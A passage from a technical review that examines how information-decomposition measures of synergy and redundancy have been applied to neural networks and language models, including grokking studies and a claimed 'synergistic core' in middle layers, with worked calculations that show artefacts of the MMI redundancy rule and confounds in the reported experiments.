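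Riedl and Rosas also ask for a second redundancy rule from a different family, one "able to disagree with the first". BROJA and MMI don't meet this condition for Gaussian variables with a single target variable, because they give the same answer there. Riedl and Rosas cite a study of cooperating language models whose findings held under both MMI and Williams and Beer's original rule. But those two rules give identical answers on all four tests above, including the 1 bit of redundancy on UNQ, so their agreement is weak evidence. BROJA would have been a more demanding second choice for discrete data with two sources.

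## Measuring synergy as a network learns harder and more varied tasks

The XOR gate is useful as a training task as well as a test of estimators. Every network that always answers correctly has the same 1 bit of synergy between its inputs and its answer. The task imposes that bit. Inside the network, however, training can settle on very different arrangements. Any of these pairs of hidden neurons would be enough to work out the answer:

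| First neuron | Second neuron | Each neuron about the answer (bits) | Synergy under MMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A | Copies B | 0 | 1 |
| On only if A is 1 and B is 0 | On only if A is 0 and B is 1 | 0.311 | 0.689 |
| A XOR B | A XOR B | 1 | 0 |

A study that reports more synergy after training may therefore have measured what the task requires, how the network happens to store it, or both.

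### More tasks, or more to remember

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained small networks, typically with one or two hidden layers of ten neurons, on tasks of increasing variety. They trained ten networks in each setting and used ReLU neurons to avoid the saturation that had misled the information bottleneck researchers. To measure synergy, they took two neurons in a layer as the sources and the whole next layer as the target, then averaged over pairs. They used MMI, checked the results with Williams and Beer's original rule, and reported synergy as a share of the mutual information.

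One experiment used reinforcement learning to train agents in Animal-AI, a simulated 3D environment. The types of barrier around the agent encoded two bits, and the parity of those bits determined whether the reward was in front of the agent or behind it. Some agents then moved on to a version with three bits, and others to versions with two bits but a longer walk to the reward. Synergy rose significantly with the third bit (*p* < 0.01), although the agents never fully mastered that task. It did not rise significantly with the longer walks, which the agents did master, so learning more tasks was not enough to raise synergy.

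In another experiment, recurrent networks learned pairs of tasks. In each task, the network received two stimuli through one group of inputs, called a modality, and had to indicate which was stronger. When training alternated between the tasks, synergy was higher for pairs that used different modalities than for pairs that used the same one (*p* < 0.0001). When the networks learned two tasks in different modalities one after the other, they partly forgot the first, and synergy was lower.

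Proca and colleagues conclude that networks use synergy to integrate several sources of information, and more generally to learn flexibly. But the synergy they measure could have a simpler explanation, because their target is a whole layer, which raises the problem of the two-bit copy again. If the first layer of an XOR network only stores A and B in separate neurons, it has integrated nothing, yet MMI counts 1 of its 2 bits as synergy. If the layer uses the second arrangement in the table, it has begun to compute XOR, and MMI again gives 1 bit of synergy, out of 1.5. BROJA gives 0 bits in the first case and 1 in the second, so it can distinguish storing from computing. Williams and Beer's rule doesn't help, because it gives the same answer as MMI for the two-bit copy.

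The same effect could produce the rise with the third bit. Suppose five of ten neurons store one random bit, the other five store another, and the next layer preserves both. Under MMI, two neurons with the same bit have no synergy, while synergy makes up 50% of the information from two neurons with different bits. The average over all 45 pairs is 28%. If the ten neurons instead store three bits, divided four, three and three, and the next layer preserves them all, the average rises to 37%, although no neuron combines bits. A second modality also gives the network more independent variables to carry.

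The longer walks don't rule this out, because they added no new bits. A better control would be a task that requires the network to report three bits separately. Since Proca and colleagues worked with pairs, they could also have used BROJA.

### Removing neurons and training with dropout

To test whether the networks need their synergistic neurons, Proca and colleagues ranked neurons by their average synergy with the others in their layer. They then silenced neurons one after another, starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking. In networks trained on logic gates, performance fell faster when they silenced the most synergistic neurons first, especially for XOR.

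They offer three possible reasons: synergistic neurons may collectively encode more information, the task may need that information to combine its inputs, and removing one neuron may damage information that several carry together. A less interesting possibility is that some neurons do nothing. A ReLU neuron that never switches on has zero synergy with every partner, and removing it changes nothing. Such neurons would rank lowest and make the highest-ranked neurons look important by comparison. Comparing synergistic neurons with others that carry as much total information would remove this effect.

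The dropout experiment has a cleaner design because the task stays the same, so any change in redundancy must come from how the networks learned. Dropout switches off random neurons at each step of training, so the network can't depend on any particular one. Proca and colleagues used rates of 0, 10, 30 and 50%. Dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both the COPY gate, whose answer is simply the first input, and the XOR gate. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed, whereas XOR networks remained sensitive to losing synergistic neurons.

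Dropout also reduced synergy and redundancy between the inputs and the first layer in COPY networks, but not in XOR networks. Proca and colleagues explain that the COPY network learns to discard the second input, which it doesn't need. This explanation matches the MMI values for a two-bit copy, which are 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy when the first layer stores both inputs, and 0 for both when it stores only the first. Under BROJA, the network would instead lose 1 bit of unique information.

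### How many neurons must be read together

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, proposed a score for how hard it is to read the correct label from a layer. Their sources are the individual neurons of the layer, and their target is the label. The score, representational complexity, is the average number of neurons that someone must observe together to obtain a piece of information:

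$$C = \frac{1}{I(S;T)}\sum_\alpha m_\alpha\,\Pi_\alpha$$

Here *I(S;T)* is the information that all the neurons together carry about the label, Π<sub>α</sub> is the size of one PID term, and *m*<sub>α</sub> is the smallest number of neurons needed to obtain that term's information. For example, information available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together has *m* = 1. With two neurons, *C* is 1 plus the fraction of the information that is synergistic. Under MMI, the three arrangements in the XOR table therefore have *C* values of 2, 1.69 and 1.

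Ehrlich and colleagues use another redundancy rule, based on shared exclusions, the possibilities that each source would rule out on its own. This rule can give negative redundancy, and Liardi and colleagues report that supporters of such rules interpret negative terms as misinformation. Suppose the inputs of an XOR gate are both 0, so the output is 0. Someone who knows only that at least one input is 0 can rule out just the input pair 11. One of the three remaining pairs gives an output of 0, so the probability of the true output falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. The equations then give 0.585 bits of unique information from each input and 0.415 bits of synergy, so *C* is 1.415 instead of 2. Scores computed with different rules are therefore not comparable.

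Ehrlich and colleagues avoided the dispute over binning by training networks whose activations could take only a few values. Because these levels were part of the network itself, the information was finite and the estimates measured a real property of the network. In networks trained on MNIST digits and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, complexity decreased from one hidden layer to the next and over training, and it differed between the training and test images. For larger layers, the team sampled some of the neurons or treated groups of neurons as single sources.

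In 2017, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan decomposed information in small generative networks, which learn to produce data like their training data. According to Ehrlich and colleagues, the 2017 study analysed pairs of neurons and found a shift towards unique information about the target late in training. This is compatible with falling complexity, because unique information requires only one neuron. Proca and colleagues, in the 2022 preprint of their paper, cite the same study as finding that networks have more synergy in small groups of neurons than in large ones.

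One study finds that complexity falls during training, and the other finds that synergy rises with harder tasks. Both can be right because the first compares stages of training and the second compares tasks. For example, a network could store its input bits in separate neurons in the first hidden layer and compute their parity in every neuron of the last. Under MMI, *C* for the first layer is 2 with two bits and 3 with three, so it rises with task difficulty. In the last layer it is 1 in both cases, so it falls with depth. Over training, *C* for a given layer would fall if the network learned to compute parity earlier. The studies also use different targets, and a layer can keep many variables for the next layer to use while the label becomes easier to read.

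Both studies suggest the same trend with depth. Proca and colleagues found the most synergy between the inputs and the first layer. They call this result preliminary because they did not control for the size of each layer. The two-bit copy may also account for some of it.

### Before and during the jump in grokking

*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) studies grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising. The network had 250 hidden neurons and learned addition modulo 97, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 97. XOR is the same task with 2 in place of 97. If both numbers are random, neither alone carries any information about the answer, but together they carry log₂ 97 = 6.6 bits. The task therefore has 6.6 bits of synergy between the inputs and the correct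 answer, and this amount is the same before and after the jump.

Clauw and colleagues looked instead at the hidden neurons, using O-information, which is negative when synergy dominates. They trained networks on 40% of the 9,409 possible sums, with five random seeds per setting. They then sorted similar neurons into ten groups and used a Gaussian copula to estimate O-information for every combination of two or more groups. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

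Their main experiments varied weight decay, which continually shrinks the connection strengths during training. With a low value of 0.1, they describe five phases:

1. Synergy is low and redundancy is high.
2. Synergy rises rapidly as redundancy falls, and the error on unseen sums peaks.
3. Both fall.
4. Both rise rapidly.
5. Synergy falls and redundancy rises while accuracy on unseen sums increases.

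With weight decay of 2.0, synergy peaked higher and the network went straight from the second phase to the fifth, with a shorter delay before it generalised. With weight decay of 10 or 50, the networks had lower synergy and never generalised.

Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early synergy peak could predict grokking, but say the idea needs to be tested with more models and statistical tests. Weight decay strong enough to prevent learning probably suppresses many kinds of structure, so other measures might predict the failure just as well. The search also selects the most extreme of about a thousand combinations, which exaggerates both synergy and redundancy.

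Clauw and colleagues also trained the most synergistic neurons alone, with all the others set to zero. With weight decay of 2.0, these neurons generalised in fewer epochs than the full network. They take this as preliminary evidence that synergistic neurons cause generalisation. But they acknowledge that in the networks that went straight to generalising, the remaining neurons, when trained alone, did not perform very differently from the synergistic ones. This seriously weakens the claim, which depends on the contrast between the two groups.

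### A predicted change of sign

Riedl and Rosas predict that the O-information of the hidden representation will change from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy. They reason that when a target depends on several variables jointly, changing only one weight hardly improves the result, so training produces redundant representations first and synergistic ones only after many weights are coordinated. They also predict that penalising synergy during training would delay the jump. A smooth drift in O-information alongside training accuracy would count against their predictions.

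They cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support. The early shift from redundancy to synergy fits, but it comes before the jump in test accuracy, and the reported changes go the other way while accuracy is rising. The Clauw study also could not have detected a change of sign, because its search included pairs of variables, for which O-information is always exactly zero. The lowest value it found therefore could not be positive, nor the highest negative. The plots also rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1.

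Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, observed a change of sign in the opposite direction to the one predicted. They published before the prediction was made, so they were not testing it. Their classifier was a tensor network, a method from quantum physics that represents a very large table of numbers as a chain of small ones. It sorted 6 × 6 pixel images of clothing into dresses, sneakers and bags. They used a nearest-neighbour method to estimate the O-information among the scores for the three classes. It jumped from negative to positive around the eighth or ninth pass of training, which they identify with grokking. On a second task, classifying farmland from satellite images, the model overfitted and O-information stayed negative.

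They interpret redundancy between the scores as a sign of successful learning. A perfect classifier that gives the correct class a score of 1 and the others 0 is a counterexample, because its O-information is −0.415 bits when the classes are equally common. If all three scores instead depend only on whether the image shows a sneaker, O-information is +0.918 bits, even though the classifier can't tell a dress from a bag. The real model's test accuracy was below 10% for bags, compared with about 90% for sneakers, so its positive O-information may partly reflect a distinction it failed to learn. The result also doesn't refute the prediction, because class scores are not hidden units.

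Even a flip in the predicted direction would be ambiguous. Take three neurons that hold A, B and A XOR B, where A and B are independent fair bits. Their O-information is −1 bit. Each extra neuron that copies A adds 1 bit:

| Copies of A in total | O-information (bits) | Total correlation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

If weight decay removed two of three copies, O-information would flip from positive to negative without any new synergy. To distinguish more synergy from less redundancy, Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting a measure of total strength, such as total correlation, which is the sum of the neurons' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. In this example, total correlation falls from 3 bits to 1, which shows that the network has only lost duplicates. A direct test would need to track the unscaled values for the same hidden units throughout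 training, without first merging similar neurons, because merging hides the redundancy within each group.

### Synergy between an image and a question

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) apply information decomposition to large vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They use the image and the text as sources, instead of neurons. This design can detect different things depending on the target.

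Suppose a picture shows two shapes, each red or blue at random, and the text asks for the colour of either the left or the right one, also at random. The text alone carries no information about the correct answer, and the image alone carries 0.5 bits, because half the time both shapes have the same colour. Together they determine the answer, which is 1 bit, so the synergy is the remaining 0.5 bits. If the target is the correct answer, this figure depends only on the test questions, so it would be the same for any model.

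If the target is the model's own answer, synergy can show whether the model uses both inputs. A model that always reports the left shape is right 75% of the time, but its synergy is 0 because the image alone determines its answer. An evaluator who measured only accuracy could miss that the model ignores the text. But two models that give the same answer to every question have the same synergy, even if one combines image and text in its first layer and the other in its last. To find synergy that training has produced inside a model, a researcher has to use internal units as sources.

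The choice of comparison matters as well:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference in synergy or redundancy may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit and three-bit XOR (Proca and colleagues) | Network design | Task demands, or more variables stored |
| With and without dropout (Proca and colleagues) | Task | The arrangement that training produced |
| Early and late in training (Ehrlich and colleagues) | Task and network | A new arrangement, or simply better performance |
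| Weight decay of 0.1 and 2.0 (Clauw and colleagues) | Task and network design | The arrangement that training produced, or a different stage of learning |

The cleanest comparison would use networks of the same design that learned the same task to the same accuracy under different training conditions. If their hidden layers differed in synergy, the difference could not be due to the task's demands.

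## Mapping synergy and redundancy across the layers of a language model

Retraining a large language model under several conditions is too expensive for most researchers, but they can compare the parts of one trained model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did this with attention heads and expert modules in January 2026. They concluded that language models develop a "synergistic core" in their middle layers, and that this core drives performance and generalisation. Riedl and Rosas use the study as their main example of synergy inside a language model.

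The maps depend on a measure that can give unrelated units a high synergy score. The interventions show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but they don't show that synergy is why those heads matter.

### The brain study behind the procedure

The procedure comes from neuroscience. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) applied ΦID to human brain activity, with brain regions as the units. For every pair of regions, they measured synergy as Syn→Syn (persistent synergy) and redundancy as Red→Red.

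According to Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' summary of the results, synergy was highest in the default mode and executive control networks, two sets of brain regions associated with complex thought. Redundancy dominated in regions that handle sensation and movement. Humans had more synergy than other primates, and the synergistic regions were also those that expanded most in human evolution.

Luppi, Mediano and Rosas co-wrote both studies, and the language model study reuses the measure and ranking from the earlier one. A systematic fault in the measure could therefore produce the same pattern in brains and language models.

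### From sixty prompts to a map

The procedure has six steps:

1. The model writes 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts. There are ten prompts in each of six categories: correcting grammar, naming parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and social understanding.
2. At every generated token, the researchers record the length of each head's output vector. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they record the experts' outputs instead.
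3. They run ΦID on every pair of heads or experts, with tokens as time and a lag of one, and average Syn→Syn and Red→Red over time and prompts.
4. They average each head's values over all the pairs it belongs to.
5. They rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, then subtract the second rank from the first. This is the synergy-redundancy rank.
6. They average the rank within each layer, and rescale both rank and depth to run from 0 to 1 so that models of different sizes fit on one graph.

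The rank is low in early layers, high in middle layers and low again near the output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 using heads, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite using experts. They connect it with earlier findings that early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases, middle layers do the more abstract work, and late layers turn the result back into tokens.

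A head can rank as the most synergistic and still have more redundancy than synergy. Suppose three heads have synergies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits and redundancies of 3, 2 and 1 bits. Subtracting each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank gives −2, 0 and 2, so the third head counts as the most synergistic, although its redundancy is more than three times its synergy. These differences add up to zero in any model, so some heads will come out as relatively synergistic unless every head has the same rank on both lists. The graph supports the claim that middle layers are more synergistic relative to the other layers, but not the stronger claim that they have more synergy than redundancy.

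To test whether training produces the pattern, the researchers repeated the procedure on saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The upside-down U was absent at the start of training, when the ranks looked random, and appeared gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it. But if each checkpoint generates its own responses, as the procedure implies, the early checkpoints are measured on gibberish and the later ones on sensible text. Giving every checkpoint the same text would separate changes in the network from changes in its input.

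The researchers also treated the pairwise values as connection strengths in two networks, one for synergy and one for redundancy. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning that strong, short paths link most pairs of heads. The redundancy network had higher modularity, meaning that it split into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the brain.

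### Two units that never interact

The following calculation, which is original to this report, applies the published formulas to two units with no connection and no common input. Each unit's next value is 0.8 times its present value plus fresh Gaussian noise, scaled to keep the unit's variance at 1. Each unit therefore has a correlation of 0.8 with its own previous value and none with the other unit.

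A unit's present value carries −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) = 0.737 bits about its own next value. Since the units are independent, their joint present carries twice that, 1.474 bits, about their joint future. A sensible decomposition would give 0.737 bits each to Un₁→Un₁ and Un₂→Un₂, and zero everywhere else.

ΦID starts from sixteen quantities. In this table, "shared" means information that each of the two units carries separately, as calculated with MMI:

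| Present | Future: shared | Future: unit 1 | Future: unit 2 | Future: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.737 |
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0.737 | 0 | 0.737 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Both | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 1.474 |

The problem is in the top right and bottom left corners, and it is the same one as in the two-bit copy. Each unit carries 0.737 bits about the joint future, all of it about its own future, and MMI counts that amount as shared. The same happens in the other direction, from the future units to the joint present.

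To get the synergy in any row, take the value for both future units, subtract the values for unit 1 and unit 2, and add the shared value back:

- Shared: 0.737 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.737
- Unit 1: 0.737 − 0.737 − 0 + 0 = 0
- Unit 2: 0.737 − 0 − 0.737 + 0 = 0
- Both: 1.474 − 0.737 − 0.737 + 0.737 = 0.737

Combining the four results in the same way gives Syn→Syn:

$$0.737 - 0 - 0 + 0.737 = 1.474 \text{ bits}$$

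So Syn→Syn equals all the information that the pair carries about its future. The complete decomposition is:

| From | To Red | To Un₁ | To Un₂ | To Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.737 |
| Un₁ | 0 | 0.737 | 0 | −0.737 |
| Un₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.737 | −0.737 |
| Syn | 0.737 | −0.737 | −0.737 | 1.474 |

The sixteen terms add up to 1.474 bits, as they must. The two terms for storage in a single unit, Un₁→Un₁ and Un₂→Un₂, are correct and add up to the full total by themselves, so the other seven non-zero terms sum to zero. The negative terms in the full table are a sign that something is wrong, but a researcher who keeps only Syn→Syn and Red→Red sees strong synergy and no redundancy.

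Setting the two false values in the corners to zero also makes Syn→Syn zero, leaving only the two storage terms. The result therefore comes from the redundancy rule, not from ΦID's lattice of sixteen terms. The usual defence of MMI for Gaussian variables doesn't apply here because the target is the joint future of two units.

### Checking the formulas against the software

Imperial MIND Lab's *Welcome to phyid's documentation!* describes the ΦID code that the study cites. The lab's page for the main function, *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, lists a Gaussian estimator and MMI as the defaults. The figures above use the same settings but were calculated by hand, without running the code.

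A second package, BraiNets' *hoi*, uses the same MMI rule for Red→Red in *hoi.metrics.AtomsPhiID*, which gives 0 here, as in the table. Its *hoi.metrics.SynergyphiID* defines synergy as the total information minus the larger of the two units' separate contributions, and attributes this definition to Luppi and colleagues. For the two units it gives 1.474 − 0.737 = 0.737 bits, which is the sum of the bottom row of the decomposition, not Syn→Syn alone. The two packages therefore use "synergy" for different quantities, although both quantities are well above zero for units that never interact.

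It is also unclear which redundancy rule the language model study used, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce its maps. Its methods section gives Williams and Beer's original rule, which takes the smaller of the sources' information about each outcome of the target, then averages over outcomes. Riedl and Rosas say the study used MMI, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. MMI is more likely because it is the software's default, and because the printed formula sums over discrete outcomes while the vector lengths the study measures are continuous. The original rule would not obviously solve the problem, since it agrees with MMI on the two-bit copy.

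### Memory can look like integration

The example extends to units with different memories. If two units never interact, their Syn→Syn under MMI is twice the smaller of the amounts of information that each carries about its own future. A head whose output length changes slowly therefore tends to have high average synergy with the other heads, regardless of its function.

Differences in how strongly heads correlate with their own past can alone produce an upside-down U. Suppose a model has two early heads, two middle heads and two late heads, none of which interact. The middle heads have a correlation of 0.8 with their own previous values, and the others have a correlation of 0.3. The average Syn→Syn is 0.40 bits for each middle head and 0.14 bits for each of the others.

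Real heads also respond to the same text, so their output lengths are often correlated. Suppose two units still don't affect each other, but each follows a mixture of a common outside signal and a private one, all with a lag-one correlation of 0.8. The same formulas give:

| Correlation between the units at the same moment | Red→Red (bits) | Syn→Syn (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
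| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Redundancy rises and synergy falls as the units follow the common signal more closely. So a head will get a high synergy-redundancy rank if its output length persists from token to token without closely following the output lengths of other heads. That could be what distinguishes the middle layers.

The network results could have the same origin. Suppose the heads fall into several groups, each partly following its own signal, and heads in the same group have a correlation of 0.5. Red→Red is then 0.13 bits within a group and 0 between groups, so the redundancy network is modular. Syn→Syn is 1.35 bits within a group and 1.47 between groups, so the synergy network links all the heads almost equally. Global efficiency also doubles if every connection strength doubles, so comparing the two networks' efficiency requires rescaling them first.

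None of this proves that the reported core is an artefact. Middle-layer heads may well combine information, and their persistence may even be a consequence of doing so. But the maps can't distinguish the two explanations, and three inexpensive checks could:

- Plot each layer's average lag-one correlation. If it has the same upside-down U, memory is a serious rival explanation.
- Subtract the synergy that remains in a block-shuffled null, which pairs each head's activity in one response with another head's activity in a different response.
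- Repeat the maps with another redundancy rule. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* defines a version of ΦID based on common change in surprisal, which compares the sources moment by moment instead of on average, and uses MMI only to check that its results don't depend on the rule.

The distinction matters because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe what the core does as "integration". Riedl and Rosas point out that this word can mean either that the parts behave as one, which is redundancy, or that different parts cooperate, which is synergy. The two units above do neither, yet they score as high on persistent synergy as their total information allows. A high score in this procedure is therefore not enough to show that heads integrate anything.

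### Switching off the synergistic heads

Observation alone can't show whether the model depends on the core, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also switched off heads or experts one after another. They started with the highest synergy-redundancy rank and compared the effect with that of five random orders.

The researchers measured the effect as behaviour divergence. They had the altered model read text that the original model wrote, and at each token they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the altered model gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Using the same text for both models prevents one early difference from making everything after it look different.

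In all four models tested, divergence rose faster when the most synergistic units were removed first. Because a model's output probabilities can change without making its answers wrong, the researchers also measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. They added Gaussian noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads or a random selection. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant ones. Both interventions may cause part of their damage by pushing later layers into off-manifold activations.

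A greater problem is that the study doesn't describe matching the heads by depth. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, and the most redundant ones are mostly at the ends. Suppose that damaging a middle-layer head lowers performance by 3 units, damaging an outer head lowers it by 1, and half of the heads are in the middle. Even if synergy has no effect within a layer, the average drop per head would be about 3 for the synergistic group, 2 for the random group and 1 for the redundant group, which is the same order the researchers found.

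A better control would match each damaged synergistic head with a less synergistic one from the same layer. This would also keep the number of damaged heads in each layer the same, which matters because damage concentrated in a few layers may have different effects from damage spread across the model. If the synergistic heads still mattered more, depth could not be the reason.

The researchers would also need to match the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite by how often the router uses them. A rarely used expert outputs zero at most tokens, and removing it changes little, so frequency of use could affect both its rank and its importance.

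Riedl and Rosas conclude that the core is "causally necessary" for capabilities that demand integration. The experiments support only the narrower claim that damaging the heads the procedure ranks highest does more harm than damaging others. The ranking could still help an engineer decide which heads to keep, but she would want to know whether it does better than simpler guides, such as a head's layer or its average output length.

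### Training only half of the heads

In the last experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tried to improve a model by training its synergistic heads. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and updated only the more synergistic half of its heads, only the more redundant half, or a random half. They ran each version five times and tested it on MATH.

The three versions did not differ significantly after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. They did differ significantly after reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest. After 5,000 steps with eight sampled answers per step, the models whose synergistic heads were trained were the most accurate.

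The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. The value was about 1.4 for synergistic heads compared with random heads and about 5.0 for synergistic heads compared with redundant heads.

These numbers look large because repeated runs of the same training can be very similar. A *g* of 1.4 is about half a percentage point of accuracy if runs typically differ by 0.3 points, and about three points if they differ by 2. With five runs in each group, a *g* of 1.4 gives a *p*-value of about 0.04 in a *t*-test and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 2.8, so the evidence for an advantage over random heads is weak. The gap between synergistic and redundant heads is much clearer, but this comparison is also the most likely to be confounded by depth, because it compares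 middle layers with early and late ones.

For each reinforcement learning run, the researchers reported the best of several late checkpoints, chosen by score on the same benchmark. Because the scores are noisy, this raises all the results, and raises them more in conditions where accuracy fluctuates more. Fixing the checkpoint in advance or choosing it on separate problems would avoid this bias.

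Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the two kinds of training differ because supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the network, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which needs the core. The experiment can't isolate that cause because the training data also differed. The supervised runs used OpenMathInstruct-2, a separate set of worked solutions, and the reinforcement learning runs used the MATH training problems. A non-significant result from five runs could also miss a modest difference. Riedl and Rosas go further and suggest that synergistic representations need reinforcement learning to "unlock" them, but one model with 1.5 billion parameters is limited evidence for that claim.

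### A second map and a claimed phase transition

A paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, now called *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, has since reported a similar map. It shares no authors with the original study. Its March 2026 version also claimed that the division between the two kinds of head appears only when a task is hard enough.

The evidence for that claim was a pair of network drawings based on ARC, a set of test questions split into easy and challenge parts. The two kinds of head were mixed together on the easy questions but formed two groups with a clear boundary on the challenge questions. The researchers called this separation a physical phase transition.

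Two levels of difficulty can't show a phase transition, because a gradual change would also look different at its two ends. A layout algorithm produced the drawings by pulling strongly connected heads together and pushing all heads apart, so a visible boundary is at best a reason to do a statistical test. A convincing study would use many levels of difficulty, match response lengths and quantify the separation. The later revision no longer makes the claim in its main text.

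The map is a useful replication by other researchers, but it doesn't independently check the method, because they kept the lengths of head outputs, tokens as time, a lag of one, the public ΦID code, a Gaussian estimator and MMI. They changed the prompts to ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. They also standardised each time series first, but this doesn't change mutual information, so it can't remove the effect of memory.

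They subtracted Red→Red from Syn→Syn directly, rather than subtracting ranks, and interpreted a positive result as a sign that a head combines information. The two units that never interact score +1.47 bits on this measure.

Their results also give one reason for caution about the shape, because the location of the core depends on the model and on which part of each layer they measured. When they measured only the feed-forward stage of each layer, the score rose gradually from the early layers to the later intermediate ones, without a distinct middle core. The core became pronounced when they combined the feed-forward and attention stages. In Qwen3-4B, the high-scoring region was in the early to middle layers.

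The paper also contains evidence that doesn't rely on ΦID. The researchers wrote sequences that follow the same pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a simple classifier on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary. It worked best in the middle layers, where the identity of the individual words was harder to recover. This supports the view that middle layers represent abstract relations. It isn't evidence of synergy between heads, because the classifier uses each layer's combined output.

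In Gemma 3 12B, removing the highest-scoring heads again reduced accuracy most, followed by removing random heads and then the lowest-scoring ones. The researchers left the first and last layers out of this test. This removes the most extreme differences in depth, but the test still doesn't compare heads within the same layer.

### Middle layers that a model can do without

Several studies have found that removing a language model's middle layers is often not disastrous, which would be surprising if those layers were the core of the model's intelligence. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which found that the layers of language models are more redundant than expected, and work by Lawson and Aitchison (2025) on models that learn to skip middle layers. They also cite Singhal and Kim (2025), whose results suggest that early layers contribute more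 than intermediate ones.

"Redundant" means different things in the two sets of findings. In pruning research, a layer is redundant if the model works about as well without it. In ΦID, two heads are redundant if they carry the same information about the future. A head whose output no later layer uses is redundant in the pruning sense, but its output length may still persist from token to token and give it a high synergy score.

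The pruning results also complicate the argument about depth. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that damaging middle-layer heads does more harm than damaging random heads, which is the reverse of what we would expect if middle layers were simply less important than outer ones. Their ranking may identify particularly important heads, or attention in the middle layers may matter more on mathematics problems than the whole-layer results suggest. Pruning also removes a layer's contribution cleanly, while adding noise to its weights can distort the input to every later layer.

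Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues propose that middle layers look dispensable because pruning studies used tasks that don't require much integration. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* offers some support for this, citing evidence that models can still perform many tasks after layers are removed, while performance on mathematical benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH is more sensitive. But harder tasks may simply be more sensitive to any damage.

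The noise experiment can't answer the question because it used only the MATH benchmark. The behaviour-divergence experiment is more promising, since its prompts range from correcting "He go to school every day" to writing a story. If the proposal is right, removing synergistic heads should do only slightly more harm than removing other heads in the same layers when the task is grammar correction, but much more harm when the task requires several pieces of information at once.

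## Comparing language models of different sizes

Finding out whether larger models have more synergy requires comparing models of different sizes. Riedl and Rosas suggest that when resources are limited, systems that become more capable come under pressure to shift from redundancy, which is robust, to synergy, which stores more in the same number of parts. Synergy could rise or fall with model size, because a larger model is usually more capable but also has more room to store duplicate information.

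The evidence so far doesn't settle whether larger language models show more causal emergence or synergy. One published measure rises steeply with model size, but where its results can be checked against a known maximum, the differences between models are estimation error.

### Information emergence

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, treat layer depth as time. They ask how much a layer's state says about the next layer's state, first for a whole sequence and then for single tokens. For the sequence, they take the state at the last token's position, where attention has gathered information from all the earlier tokens. For the single tokens, they run the model on each of the *T* tokens alone. Their score, information emergence (IE), is the difference:

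$$IE = I(\text{sequence}_l;\,\text{sequence}_{l+1}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} I(\text{token}^t_l;\,\text{token}^t_{l+1})$$

IE resembles Ψ, but it subtracts an average instead of a sum, and it measures how well each token predicts its own next state instead of the sequence's next state. A positive IE is therefore not evidence of synergy. Suppose two tokens each carry one random bit, and the last position stores both. The sequence term is 2 bits and the average token term is 1 bit, so IE is 1 bit. With the tokens as units, Ψ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

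Chen and colleagues compared eight models, from the smallest GPT-2 (about 100 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). The models attempted one- and two-digit arithmetic problems after seeing two worked examples. IE rose steeply between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and scores on the problems improved at around 10 billion. The researchers see a connection between the two.

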